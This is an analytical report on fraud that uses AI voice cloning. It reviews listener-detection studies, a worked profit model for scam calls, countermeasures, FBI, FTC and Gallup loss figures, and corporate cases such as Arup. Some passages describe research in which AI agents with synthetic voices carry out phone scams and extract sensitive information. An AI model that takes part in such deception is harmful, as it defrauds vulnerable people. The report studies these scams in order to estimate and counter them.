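Barrington and colleagues used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans, then asked 304 listeners whether pairs of short clips came from the same person. They did not tell the listeners that some voices were synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" for 83 percent of the pairs that matched a real recording with its clone, compared with 100 percent for two real recordings of one speaker and 11 percent for two different people whose voices software had matched as similar. A clone was therefore a far better likeness than a similar-sounding stranger. But the old distress scam worked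 without a good likeness, so a clone would not necessarily bring in seven times as many payments.

Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, where guessing would give 50 percent. Listeners were more accurate with longer clips and unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 percent for scripted clips and 77 percent for unscripted ones, and it reached 83 percent when speakers read out a question and then answered it. The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the follow-up could not separate the two effects. Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking with open-ended questions. The advice is reasonable but has not been tested on real calls.

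Listeners were worse at telling clones from real voices in Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. The clones were made from about four minutes of recordings from each of 40 speakers. Fifty British listeners called the clones human 58 percent of the time and the real voices 62 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment with 50 listeners, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. Generic synthetic voices, which did not copy a specific person, passed as human only about 40 percent of the time.

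The experiments by Lavan and colleagues also show how much these percentages depend on the test. Listeners called the same human recordings human 81 percent of the time when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but only 62 percent of the time when the others were clones, apparently because good fakes made them doubt real voices. The researchers had also removed breaths and background noise from every recording, which listeners might have used as cues, reliably or not.

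The largest test, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, November 2026), collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners thought they were hearing two different people in 41 percent of responses when a real recording was paired with a clone of the same speaker, compared with 31 percent when both recordings were real.

On this evidence, clones did about ten percentage points worse than genuine recordings. The overall acceptance rate was also well below the roughly 80 percent that Barrington and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Tang and Groh took recordings from different interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice varies, while Barrington's speakers recorded themselves answering a set of prompts. The two studies also used different software. The 80 percent figure describes one set of recordings and one cloning service, so forecasters should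 not treat it as the chance that a scam call succeeds.

### Relatives, phone lines and fear

In most of these tests the listeners did not know the speaker, but a grandmother has heard her grandson's voice for years. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* compared the two situations by cloning the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. People who knew the speaker found the clones less trustworthy than the recordings or about equally trustworthy, while strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design (2026)* reports a similar result: participants often recognized a familiar voice from its clone, but the clone did not evoke their fuller impression of the person.

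A clone may work best on someone who knows the speaker only moderately well, such as an employee who has heard the director in a few meetings. Zhang, Xian and Schaub, in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, interviewed seven people about their experiences of deepfake scams and found that impersonations of moderately familiar people were easier to believe. Seven interviews are too few to show how general this is.

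*You Creep! It Really Worked! (2025)* is the closest test to a real distress scam. It recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned voices, and placed mock scam phone calls that appeared to come from a trusted number, whereas Del Mastro's call came from an unknown one. The combination of a familiar voice and a familiar number was highly persuasive. The study made too few calls to establish a success rate, and because it used the voice and number together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

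A poor phone line could help the criminal by hiding flaws in the clone, and it does not seem to make cloned speech hard to follow. In research from University College London and the University of Roehampton, reported by AIP Publishing, listeners understood clones more easily than human speakers in noisy conditions. However, a clone that is easy to understand may still not sound like the listener's daughter.

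In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people scripted openings of bank, tax, lottery and prize scam calls, half of them spoken by AI. The listeners correctly identified the voice as human or AI only 37.5 percent of the time. The paper describes this as worse than chance, but it counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, so the score shouldn't be compared with 50 percent. A separate analysis found that listeners could barely tell the two kinds of voice apart. Many took hesitations and an "um" as signs of a human speaker, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both. The AI voices were also generic, so the experiment provides little evidence about impersonating a particular person.

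None of these experiments measured whether frightened people would send their own money. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool in real life, when they are not concentrating on the voice. That is plausible, but a real victim can also ask a question only the relative could answer, or call the relative directly.

### Replacing the caller

Voice cloning lets a criminal sound like the person they are impersonating. Other AI systems can hold the phone conversation in the criminal's place, which matters more if labour limits the number of calls.

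*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams (2024)* showed that language models with synthetic voices could carry out the actions in common phone scams, including trying again when the victim supplied wrong information, but it did not test whether they could persuade anyone to cooperate. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks (2024)* tested persuasion with a system that held its own phone conversations with volunteers and tried to obtain sensitive information. Of the volunteers who had heard nothing about the risks of disclosure, 77 percent gave the information away, compared with 33 percent of those who received the strongest warning. People may be much more careful with their savings than these volunteers were with information in a study.

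How widely criminals use such tools is less clear. A Gallup survey of American adults found that 12 percent of the scams people reported for 2025 involved AI or a deepfake, according to Arshad. The figure covers fake pictures and videos as well as voices, and it depends on what victims noticed. It suggests that fraudsters regularly use AI, but that most scams either don't involve it or use it without the victim noticing. Laboratory demonstrations cannot show how often criminals clone voices, because a criminal who could do so may earn more by sending fake toll notices by text message.

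### When a better voice pays

A simple model helps explain when cloning is worth the trouble:

profit per call = chance of payment × amount kept − cost of the call.

All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that a victim who pays sends $5,000 and that mules and launderers take $2,000 of it, leaving $3,000. A human impostor succeeds with 1 percent of calls, and each call costs $10 in wages and other expenses. The average profit is

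0.01 × $3,000 − $10 = $20 per call.

A cloned voice raises the chance of payment to 1.5 percent, but finding the right relative and a voice sample raises the cost to $15. The profit is then

0.015 × $3,000 − $15 = $30 per call.

The extra $5 is worth spending if it raises the chance of payment by more than $5 ÷ $3,000, or about 0.17 percentage points. If the criminal keeps only $300 from each victim, the clone has to raise the chance by 1.7 points, almost tripling the success rate. Cloning therefore suits frauds with large payments and carefully chosen victims.

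The result changes if the gang cannot collect all the money victims are willing to send. Suppose its callers can make 1,000 calls a week but its mules can handle only eight payments. The human impostor needs 800 calls to get eight payments, which cost $8,000. The clone needs only about 533 calls, but at $15 each they also cost $8,000. Either way, the gang keeps $24,000 from victims and makes $16,000 in profit. Even a clone that doubled the human impostor's success rate to 2 percent would add only $2,000 a week in profit, compared with $25,000 if the gang had enough mules.

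An automated caller that costs $1 per call and persuades only 0.4 percent of people would work differently:

| Method | Profit per call | Calls possible per week | Weekly profit with enough mules | Weekly profit if mules can handle eight payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human impostor | $20 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Cloned voice, human caller | $30 | 1,000 | $30,000 | $16,000 |
| Automated caller | $11 | 10,000 | $110,000 | $22,000 |

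The automated caller earns the least per call, but it makes so many calls that it earns the most in a week. If the mules can handle only eight payments, its advantage is much smaller, and the profit could not exceed $24,000 even if calls were free.

The chance that a call leads to payment is hard to estimate. Ma and colleagues studied scam reports, and nearly half of those in the category that includes posing as a friend or relative mentioned a loss. But people who hang up at once seldom file a report, and the category also includes fake charities and long frauds in which the criminal builds a relationship with the victim. The success rate per call must be far lower than half, and the reports cannot show whether a cloned voice raises it.

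### What countermeasures change

The model also helps sort the countermeasures by the stage of the fraud and the term of the formula that they affect.

| Countermeasure | Stage | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Consent checks and limited release of cloning tools | Making the speech | Higher cost |
| Robocall rules | Placing the call | Higher cost |
| Warnings, secret words and calling back | Applying pressure | Lower chance of payment |
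| Payment delays | Collecting the money | Smaller amount kept |

Consent checks vary in strength between voice-cloning products. In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six products, which Arshad summarizes. Four let researchers easily clone a voice from public audio and required only that the user tick a box confirming they had the legal right to do so. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder, which shows that stronger checks are practical. The test did not measure fraud, and a criminal blocked by one company can try another or run an open model.

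In March 2024 OpenAI announced that it was limiting Voice Engine, which could clone a voice from a 15-second sample, to a small group of partners. They had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. The restriction kept criminals from openly signing up for one good product, but others were already on sale. It probably had little effect on the total amount of fraud, though nobody can count the calls that a wider release would have added.

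In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on telephone calls. Companies and campaigns therefore generally need a person's consent before robocalling them with one. The ruling gives regulators a clearer basis for fines, which matters to businesses that can be found and have something to lose. It is unlikely to deter a distress scammer, who was already committing fraud and may be abroad.

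Phone companies can also confirm that a caller's number is genuine. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings (2024)* describes an earlier test of an on-screen "Verified Number" label. The label helped people decide whether to trust a call but did not show what the caller wanted. A criminal calling from a legitimately registered number could benefit from it.

Training people to recognize synthetic speech by ear looks less promising than teaching them to check suspicious calls. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it. Bhatti and colleagues found that people who had taken a cybersecurity awareness course still misjudged an average of 9.6 of 16 clips, almost the same as the whole group's average of 10. By contrast, the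 difference between 77 and 33 percent in the automated-call experiment suggests that a warning about what callers ask for can help, although many people still comply.

A family that has agreed on a secret word can use it to check a caller's identity without having to tell a cloned voice from a real one. Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw it as the only immediate defence against a faked family emergency. Evidence that it reduces losses is lacking, and a panicking parent may forget to ask for it. Ringing the relative on their usual number needs no preparation. Such a call ended the Del Mastro fraud, but only after she had paid.

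Companies can make such a call compulsory before a large transfer. As Xavier describes it, an employee confirms the request through a separate channel, such as a phone number already on file, so a criminal would have to control both channels. The employee has to start the second contact. In a 2020 fraud listed by Erukude and colleagues, criminals backed up a cloned director's voice with forged emails and persuaded a bank manager to authorize 17 transfers. The emails looked like independent confirmation but came from the same people. The reasoning behind the call-back rule is strong, but Xavier gives no figures comparing companies with and without one.

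Payment delays work even when the victim believes the caller. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In the model, a delay that let banks stop half of the payments would reduce the average amount kept from $3,000 to $1,500. Profit per call would fall by three-quarters, from $20 to $5 for the human impostor and from $30 to $7.50 for the clone. The real effect depends on how often banks identify fraudulent payments and whether victims, coached by the caller, insist on sending the money anyway. Since the British rule covers every kind of payment fraud, a fall in total losses would not show how many cloned-voice scams it had stopped. Researchers would need to compare the payments banks held with similar ones they let through, and to know which victims had heard a clone.

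## What official fraud records and victim surveys show

The most detailed American figures on criminals' use of AI come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's website for reporting online crime. The FBI published losses to AI-related crime for the first time in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

### The FBI's first figures on AI

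IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. The FBI marked 22,364 of them (2.2 percent) as AI-related, with reported losses of $893.3 million (4.3 percent of the total). The average reported loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

The label is very loose because the FBI applies it whenever the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". It would cover a complaint from a mother who says she heard a clone of her daughter's voice. On a literal reading, it would also cover one from an investor who lost his savings on a website that promised profits from an "AI trading robot", even if the robot never existed. It would miss a complaint from a victim who heard a clone and never suspected it, unless the complaint mentioned AI for some other reason.

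The FBI believes it is missing many cases. It compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and takes the gap as proof that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI.

These are the crime types that matter most for voice cloning, along with the largest ones:

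| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses to that crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
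| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses. The FBI says these fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations at once, and to fake videos and voices of celebrities or chief executives endorsing a scheme. A fake endorsement in a celebrity's voice is voice cloning, but it has little in common with a call that imitates a grandson in distress. The FBI doesn't divide the $632 million between chatbots, fake videos and cloned voices.

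In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money or data. Companies and individuals filed 24,768 BEC complaints with the FBI in 2025 and lost $3.05 billion. Only 135 of the complaints mentioned AI, and they made up about 1 percent of the losses. Not all of that 1 percent involved voice cloning, because the FBI also includes emails that a chatbot wrote in the style of a chief executive. With so few complaints, one loss the size of Arup's $25 million would account for most of the AI-related total.

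People aged 60 and over filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but reported 39 percent of the losses, or $352.5 million. Grandparent scams probably don't account for most of that amount. The average loss in their complaints was about $112,000, far more than a distress scam typically takes, and the FBI's figure for such scams is tiny by comparison. AARP, the American organization for older people, does mention cloned voices in "family in distress" calls when it describes the $893 million in total AI-related losses.

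That figure is "over $5 million", and it appears in a paragraph on confidence and romance fraud, the category that includes distress scams. The FBI first gives the category's $19 million in losses with a likely link to AI. It then says that criminals use voice cloning in distress scams to mimic a loved one, and that victims claimed losses of more than $5 million to distress scams in 2025. The $5 million could therefore cover every distress scam reported that year, only those in which the victim mentioned AI, or only those with a cloned voice. The wording favours the first reading, but its place in a chapter on AI favours the other two. On any of these readings, reported losses to scams that cloned a loved one's voice were probably well under 1 percent of the $893 million.

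### Totals that do not match the tables

The FBI gives each complaint exactly one crime type, so the figures for each type should add up to the total. In the AI tables, they add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million. That leaves 8,868 complaints, or 40 percent of the total, and $94.8 million with no listed crime type.

The main tables for 2025 have the same problem, since their crime types cover only 768,452 of the 1,008,597 complaints and $20.30 billion of the $20.88 billion in reported losses. Perhaps IC3's analysts never classify some complaints, since the FBI says only that they review them "as appropriate". However, the FBI also says that a label such as "AI Related" becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type, which would mean that every complaint with that label has a crime type. The FBI's notes on its data do not explain the gap.

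The gap greatly changes some percentages. Investment fraud is 19 percent of all AI-related complaints but 32 percent of those with a listed type. For voice cloning, the missing $94.8 million is more than two and a half times the AI-related BEC losses and the distress-scam losses combined. There is no reason to think cloned voices are concentrated in the missing losses, but that would be consistent with the tables.

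### Distress scams as cloning became cheap

The FBI did not use its AI label before 2025, so the label cannot show a trend. Earlier reports give some figures for distress scams, with or without a cloned voice. The FBI's *2021 IC3 Elder Fraud Report*, *2022 Elder Fraud Report* and *2023 Elder Fraud Report* cover people over 60. For 2024, the FBI published a figure for "emergency scams" against people of any age.

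| Year | Who complained | Complaints or victims | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | People over 60 | Over 450 | About $6.5 million |
| 2022 | People over 60 | Almost 400 | About $3.8 million |
| 2023 | People over 60 | Over 200 | About $2.3 million |
| 2024 | All ages | 357 | $2.7 million |
| 2025 | Unclear | Not given | Over $5 million |

Reported losses from these calls fell by about two-thirds between 2021 and 2023. Total losses reported by people over 60 doubled over the same two years, from $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion, so older people had not stopped filing complaints. Losses from the calls were lowest in 2023, the year Microsoft described VALL-E and the FTC warned families about cloned voices. The fall would be surprising if cheap cloning had quickly caused a large increase in these calls.

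The numbers are small, though. IC3 now receives about 3,000 complaints a day, so all the emergency scams reported to it in 2024 equal about three hours of complaints. IC3 is also not the obvious place to report a phone call, and a grandmother who handed cash to a courier may well have gone to the local police instead. Only about half of the people who complained in 2023 gave an age, and some of the others were presumably over 60, so the change from "over 200" to 357 may not be an increase.

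The rise in 2025 looks better supported. If the $5 million covers all distress scams, losses nearly doubled in a year. If it covers only those involving AI, victims lost more to AI-related distress scams alone than they had to all emergency scams in 2024. Publicity could explain some of the rise, because the FBI warned about cloned voices in December 2024 and victims may have become more willing to report. The 2025 figure is still below what people over 60 alone reported losing in 2021.

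An effect of voice cloning might also show up in larger crime categories. The table compares reported losses in 2022, before good cloning was widely available, with losses in 2025.

| Crime type | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | $241 million | $798 million | +232% |
| Tech and customer support | $807 million | $2,135 million | +165% |
| Investment | $3,312 million | $8,649 million | +161% |
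| Confidence and romance | $736 million | $929 million | +26% |
| Business email compromise | $2,742 million | $3,047 million | +11% |
| All losses reported to IC3 | $10.3 billion | $20.9 billion | +103% |

A familiar voice is most useful to a scammer posing as a relative or a boss, and those frauds fall under the two categories that grew least. A scammer posing as a tax official or technician only needs to sound competent, and losses to those scams more than doubled. This is fairly good evidence that something other than voice cloning drove most of the growth in fraud. It is weaker evidence about how much cloning helped scammers, since losses to business email compromise (BEC) might have fallen without cloning as companies tightened their payment checks.

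Confidence and romance losses rose by $257 million, or 38 percent, in 2025. Distress scams took a little over $5 million that year, so even if they had taken nothing in 2024, they could explain only about 2 percent of the increase.

The FTC's figures support the same conclusion. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, and almost a third of all fraud reports were about impostors. Those posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion, and those posing as government agencies took about $920 million. Some of the costliest cases did not require a familiar voice, because they began with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that led victims to move money to "protect" it.

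That leaves about $1.6 billion for all other impostors, including fake relatives and fake romantic partners. This group is too mixed for its total to be a useful upper limit on losses to cloned voices. Adding the FTC's figures to the FBI's could count the same victim twice, because the FTC's database combines its own reports with those from nearly 180 other sources, including government agencies.

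Large losses also distort the trend. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official attributed part of the year's rise to a sharp increase in reports of losses of $100,000 or more. A few thousand people losing their retirement savings can raise the total even if the number of victims hardly changes.

### What victims told Gallup

A survey can find victims who never complained to anyone. For *United States of Scams* (2026), published in June, Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February. It recruited them mostly by dialling random phone numbers, so they should represent the population much better than volunteers for an online poll would.

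Gallup worked with the Stop Scams Alliance, which had brought together the survey's funders. The funders include JPMorganChase, AT&T, Meta, foundations linked to banks and brokers, a company that owns several dating apps, and Feedzai and Netcraft, which sell fraud protection. Many of these companies have an interest in how large the problem looks or who gets blamed for it. Gallup says the findings are its own, and it published its calculation and the wording of its main questions, which makes the results easier to check than most figures on fraud.

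About 6 percent of adults had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, which Gallup scales up to 15.1 million people. Gallup multiplied the share of victims by the adult population and by their average loss:

0.058 × 267,241,508 × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion.

Gallup's estimate is more than four times the $16 billion in the FTC's records, but it is very uncertain. About 300 people in the sample had been victims themselves, and a few large losses dominate an average like this. Each respondent represents roughly 52,000 adults, so one person who lost $50,000 would add about $2.6 billion to the national total. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The total could also be too low, because respondents described only the costliest scam in their household and some victims will have forgotten theirs or chosen not to mention it.

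The 12 percent figure for scams involving AI that Arshad reported also comes from this survey. The 472 respondents who had lost money in 2025, or lived with someone who had, answered Gallup's question "Did the scam include any of the following?", and one of the options was AI or a deepfake. Twelve percent of those respondents is about 57 people, and with sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 to 15 percent.

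Someone who bought shoes from a website with computer-generated photographs or exchanged messages with a chatbot could truthfully answer yes. Seventeen percent of scams began with an online purchase and 15 percent with a phone call. Scammers most often impersonated technicians, bank employees, officials and financial advisers, in that order.

The 12 percent is also more than five times the 2.2 percent of IC3 complaints that mention AI. A likely reason is that Gallup asked every victim about possible AI use, while the FBI applies its label only when a complaint mentions AI. Reading the word "deepfake" on a questionnaire may lead people to remember a detail they would otherwise have left out, or to suspect something that didn't happen. The samples also differ, since IC3 receives many complaints about hacking, harassment and other matters that Gallup would not count as scams.

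A survey of this size will include few, if any, victims of a rare fraud. If cloned voices tricked 10,000 Americans out of money in a year, the expected number among Gallup's 5,173 respondents would be about 0.2, and with 100,000 victims it would be about two. The survey therefore gives a good idea of how common scams are, but even if Gallup had asked about cloned voices directly, the sample would have been too small to distinguish a small voice-cloning problem from a moderately large one.

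### Why 12 percent of scams is not 12 percent of losses

Gallup doesn't report losses from scams involving AI separately. Taking 12 percent of the $68 billion total gives $8.2 billion, but this assumes that those scams cost as much on average as scams without AI.

The assumption matters because losses are so uneven. Half of the households' scams cost $500 or less, while the average was $5,578. A hundred scams with that average would cost $557,800 in total, and at the survey's rate of 12 percent, 12 of them would involve AI. If each of the 12 cost $500, AI scams would account for $6,000, or 1 percent of the losses. If each cost $20,000, they would account for $240,000, or 43 percent.

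In IC3's figures, AI-related complaints make up 2.2 percent of all complaints but 4.3 percent of losses, because so many of them concern investment fraud. Scams that use a cloned voice to pose as a relative would lower the average loss per AI-related complaint, because emergency scams in 2024 cost victims about $7,600 on average, far less than the average AI-related complaint in 2025.

Another problem with the $8.2 billion figure is that it combines numbers from different groups. The 12 percent comes from scams on anyone in the household, while the $68 billion comes only from respondents who had been victims themselves. The groups overlap heavily, but their average losses differed ($5,578 and $4,371), so the 12 percent may not apply to the $68 billion.

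### How many losses go unreported

In Gallup's survey, victims reported 79 percent of scams to someone, usually a bank. They reported only 10 percent to the FTC and 7 percent to federal law enforcement, which includes IC3. Thirteen percent reached at least one of the two. Among victims who told nobody, most thought reporting wouldn't get their money back, and 58 percent were unsure where to report the scam.

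Dividing an official figure by 0.13 multiplies it by about 7.7. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, seems to have scaled up the FBI's figure in a similar way. Its estimate of losses to AI fraud is $6.3 billion, almost exactly seven times the FBI's $893.3 million. A multiplier of seven means that victims report about 14 percent of losses.

This method wrongly treats the share of scams reported as the share of money reported. Victims are more likely to report large losses. Gallup found that 3 percent of scams under $125 reached the FTC or a federal agency, compared with 11 percent of those between $125 and $1,999 and 20 percent of those of $2,000 or more. Most of the money in the FBI's AI figures comes from large losses, so the 20 percent rate is the better one to apply. The total would then be five times the recorded amount, or about $4.5 billion.

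The multiplier may be larger, because the 20 percent includes people who reported only to the FTC, so the share who reported to IC3 must be smaller. All these rates are also based on few people, since only 59 respondents described a scam that had reached the FTC or a federal agency.

A comparison of total losses avoids some of these problems. IC3 recorded $17.70 billion in losses to online fraud in 2025. Without BEC, which mostly hits companies, this leaves $14.65 billion, a reasonable match for the frauds in Gallup's survey. The multiplier is then

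$68 billion ÷ $14.65 billion ≈ 4.6.

Gallup's confidence interval gives a range from 2.3 to 7.8. If victims of AI-related fraud report their losses as often as other victims do, actual losses to the frauds that the FBI calls AI-related were about $4.1 billion, with a range of $2 billion to $7 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's $6.3 billion is near the top of this range. It should not serve as a figure for voice cloning, because distress scams and BEC together make up only about 4 percent of the FBI total it seems to come from.

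### What other countries count

Fraud statistics outside the United States usually classify a case by the criminal's story or method of contact. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, separates payments to people posing as police or bank staff from payments to those posing as a chief executive. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre has a category for emergency scams, which includes calls from people posing as grandchildren. Singapore police count "fake friend" calls, and Hong Kong police have a "Guess Who" category for callers who get the victim to supply a name. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre reports losses by type of scam and by method of contact, such as phone or text message.

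None of these categories separates criminals who use a cloned voice from those who put on an accent. The categories are still useful for testing a forecast about calls from fake relatives by any method. If losses from these calls stayed flat in a country where cloning tools were cheap and worked well in the local language, cloning would be unlikely to have increased them much. A rise would be harder to interpret, because "fake friend" and "Guess Who" calls succeeded for years without any cloning.

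### A range for American losses

The FBI and Gallup figures give a rough range for what Americans lost in 2025 to criminals who used a cloned voice to pose as a relative, colleague or business contact. Most of the warnings described frauds of this kind. The range covers all losses to these frauds, including any money the criminals would have stolen without voice cloning.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
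| Reported losses to fake relatives | $5.0 million | $7.9 million |
| Share that involved a cloned voice | Half | All |
| Multiplier for unreported losses | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Multiplier for clones that victims did not notice | 1 | 2 |
| **Losses to cloned relatives** | **$5.8 million** | **$123 million** |
| Reported BEC losses that mention AI | $30.3 million | $30.3 million |
| Share that involved a cloned voice | One-tenth | All |
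| Multiplier for unreported losses | 1 | 2 |
| Multiplier for clones that victims did not notice | 1 | 2 |
| **Losses to cloned colleagues and business contacts** | **$3.0 million** | **$121 million** |
| **Total** | **About $9 million** | **About $244 million** |

The low column is based on the assumptions that the $5 million covers all distress scams and that half of it went to callers using a cloned voice. The high column is based on the assumption that all of it went to such callers. It also includes the $2.9 million in AI-related extortion, because the FBI may file fake kidnappings like the one that fooled Deborah Del Mastro under that heading. Most of that extortion probably took other forms, such as threats to publish intimate pictures, so the full $2.9 million is probably too much to add.

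The household multipliers come from the comparison with Gallup. They could be too low for distress scams, because people scammed by phone may be less likely than other victims to report to an internet crime centre. There is no similar comparison for companies, so their multiplier of 2 in the high column is a guess. Each increase of 1 in that multiplier would add about $61 million to the total.

The high column doubles the losses to account for clones that victims failed to notice. In the listening test by Barrington and colleagues, people recognized 61 percent of clones when asked to look for them, and someone in a panic would probably do worse. But a victim who learns within hours that their grandson was safe at home may blame AI even if the caller was a human impersonator. The low column allows for this only by halving the distress-scam losses.

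The largest uncertainty, which the table leaves out, is how much investment fraud used cloned voices for fake endorsements. If a quarter of the AI-related investment losses involved the cloned voice of a celebrity or executive, that would be $158 million in reported losses. Applying the high multipliers raises this to about $2.5 billion, ten times everything else in the high column combined. Whether losses to voice cloning were in the millions or the billions therefore depends mainly on whether fake endorsements count and how much of the investment money they brought in.

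The $94.8 million with no listed crime type matters less, because spreading it across the categories in proportion to their losses would raise the high total by about 12 percent.

Even under the generous assumptions, losses to calls from fake relatives come to $123 million, about 0.2 percent of the $68 billion that Gallup estimates Americans lost to scams. The FBI could narrow the range considerably by asking people who complain about a phone call whether they recognized the voice and whose they thought it was.

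## Company losses and insurance claims

A company that pays an impostor usually leaves better evidence than a family does, including emails, bank records, an insurance claim and sometimes a court filing. These records show how much money moved and where it went, but they seldom show whether anyone cloned a voice.

| Case | Money sent | Who concluded that AI was used | Other means of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
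| British energy firm, 2019 | €220,000 | The insurer's fraud expert | None reported |
| Hong Kong branch of a Japanese company, 2020 | $35 million | Emirati investigators | Forged emails, a fake lawyer |
| Arup, 2024 | $25.6 million | Hong Kong police and Arup | Phishing email, faked video, instant messages |
| Calls in the Italian defence minister's name, 2025 | €980,000 | Newspapers | Fake officials, faked caller numbers |
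| Companies in a US indictment, 2024–2026 | About $129 million (alleged) | US prosecutors | Emails, secrecy agreements, fake lawyers |

### The energy firm and the fake acquisition

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed was his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the executive recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. He paid. The criminals called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and then a third time to ask for another payment. The executive refused because the reimbursement had not arrived and the last call came from an Austrian number.

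Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, concluded that the criminals had used AI. He believed they had used commercial software, and when he tried one such product on his own voice, the result sounded real to him. His test showed only that cloning was possible. Investigators identified no suspects, and The Wall Street Journal mentions no recording of the calls. Cloning software was still fairly crude in 2019, and the caller had to hold a conversation. A good mimic with a German accent would explain the evidence about as well, though in either case the fraud depended almost entirely on the voice.

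The voice was one part of a larger deception in the $35 million fraud of January 2020. The main public record is the US Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner’s Appointment* (2021), a request for a court's help in getting bank records for investigators in Dubai. A caller who sounded like the company's director told a branch manager that the company was about to acquire another business. Emails in the director's name confirmed it. A supposed lawyer, "Martin Zelner", then sent the manager a letter of authorization from the director and asked for the money.

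Only one sentence in the filing attributes the director's voice to "deep voice" technology. It cites the Emirati investigation without explaining how the investigators reached that finding. The manager had no reason to know the lawyer's voice, so the fraudsters did not need to clone it. The forged emails and letter probably mattered at least as much as the phone call.

Later accounts have misreported the case. Erukude and colleagues describe the victim as a bank in the United Arab Emirates and report 17 wire transfers. The filing refers to at least 17 defendants and gives no total for the transfers. Forbes, which uncovered the filing, updated its story in May 2023 after the Emirati foreign ministry explained that the victim was a Japanese business. Calling the victim a bank changes the lesson of the case, because a bank that released $35 million to a cloned voice would have had a serious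 failure in its identity checks, while a manager who pays for a fictitious acquisition has fallen for a familiar fraud, possibly with a cloned voice added.

### What happened at Arup

The evidence that AI was used is much stronger in the Arup case. Baron Chan, a senior police officer, said the scammers had taken video and audio of the people they impersonated from YouTube and used deepfake technology to imitate their voices (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Arup later confirmed that the criminals had used fake voices and images (Fortune, 2024).

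According to the police account in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the employee first received a phishing email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The conference was a recording and nobody in it answered him, though many retellings suggest that he talked with synthetic colleagues. The fraudster gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of the payment instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five local accounts.

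The fraud began with an email, which raised suspicion. The video and cloned voices in the meeting overcame that suspicion, and the fraudsters then directed the payments by text message. No one can separate the effect of the faces from that of the voices. Since the meeting involved no conversation, a question from the employee might have exposed the fraud.

Criminals used much the same method on another company in Hong Kong that May. An employee of a trading company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a chief financial officer and joined a video conference that lasted nearly 30 minutes. The company lost almost HK$4 million (about $500,000). Police believed the criminals had altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

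### The minister who needed a ransom

In early February 2025, callers posing as Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and his staff asked some of the country's richest business families for money to free kidnapped journalists. Euronews (2025) reported that the scammers had used an AI-generated voice and asked for about €1 million. The Star's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025) made the same claim, citing Italian newspaper reports, while ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) qualified it with "allegedly".

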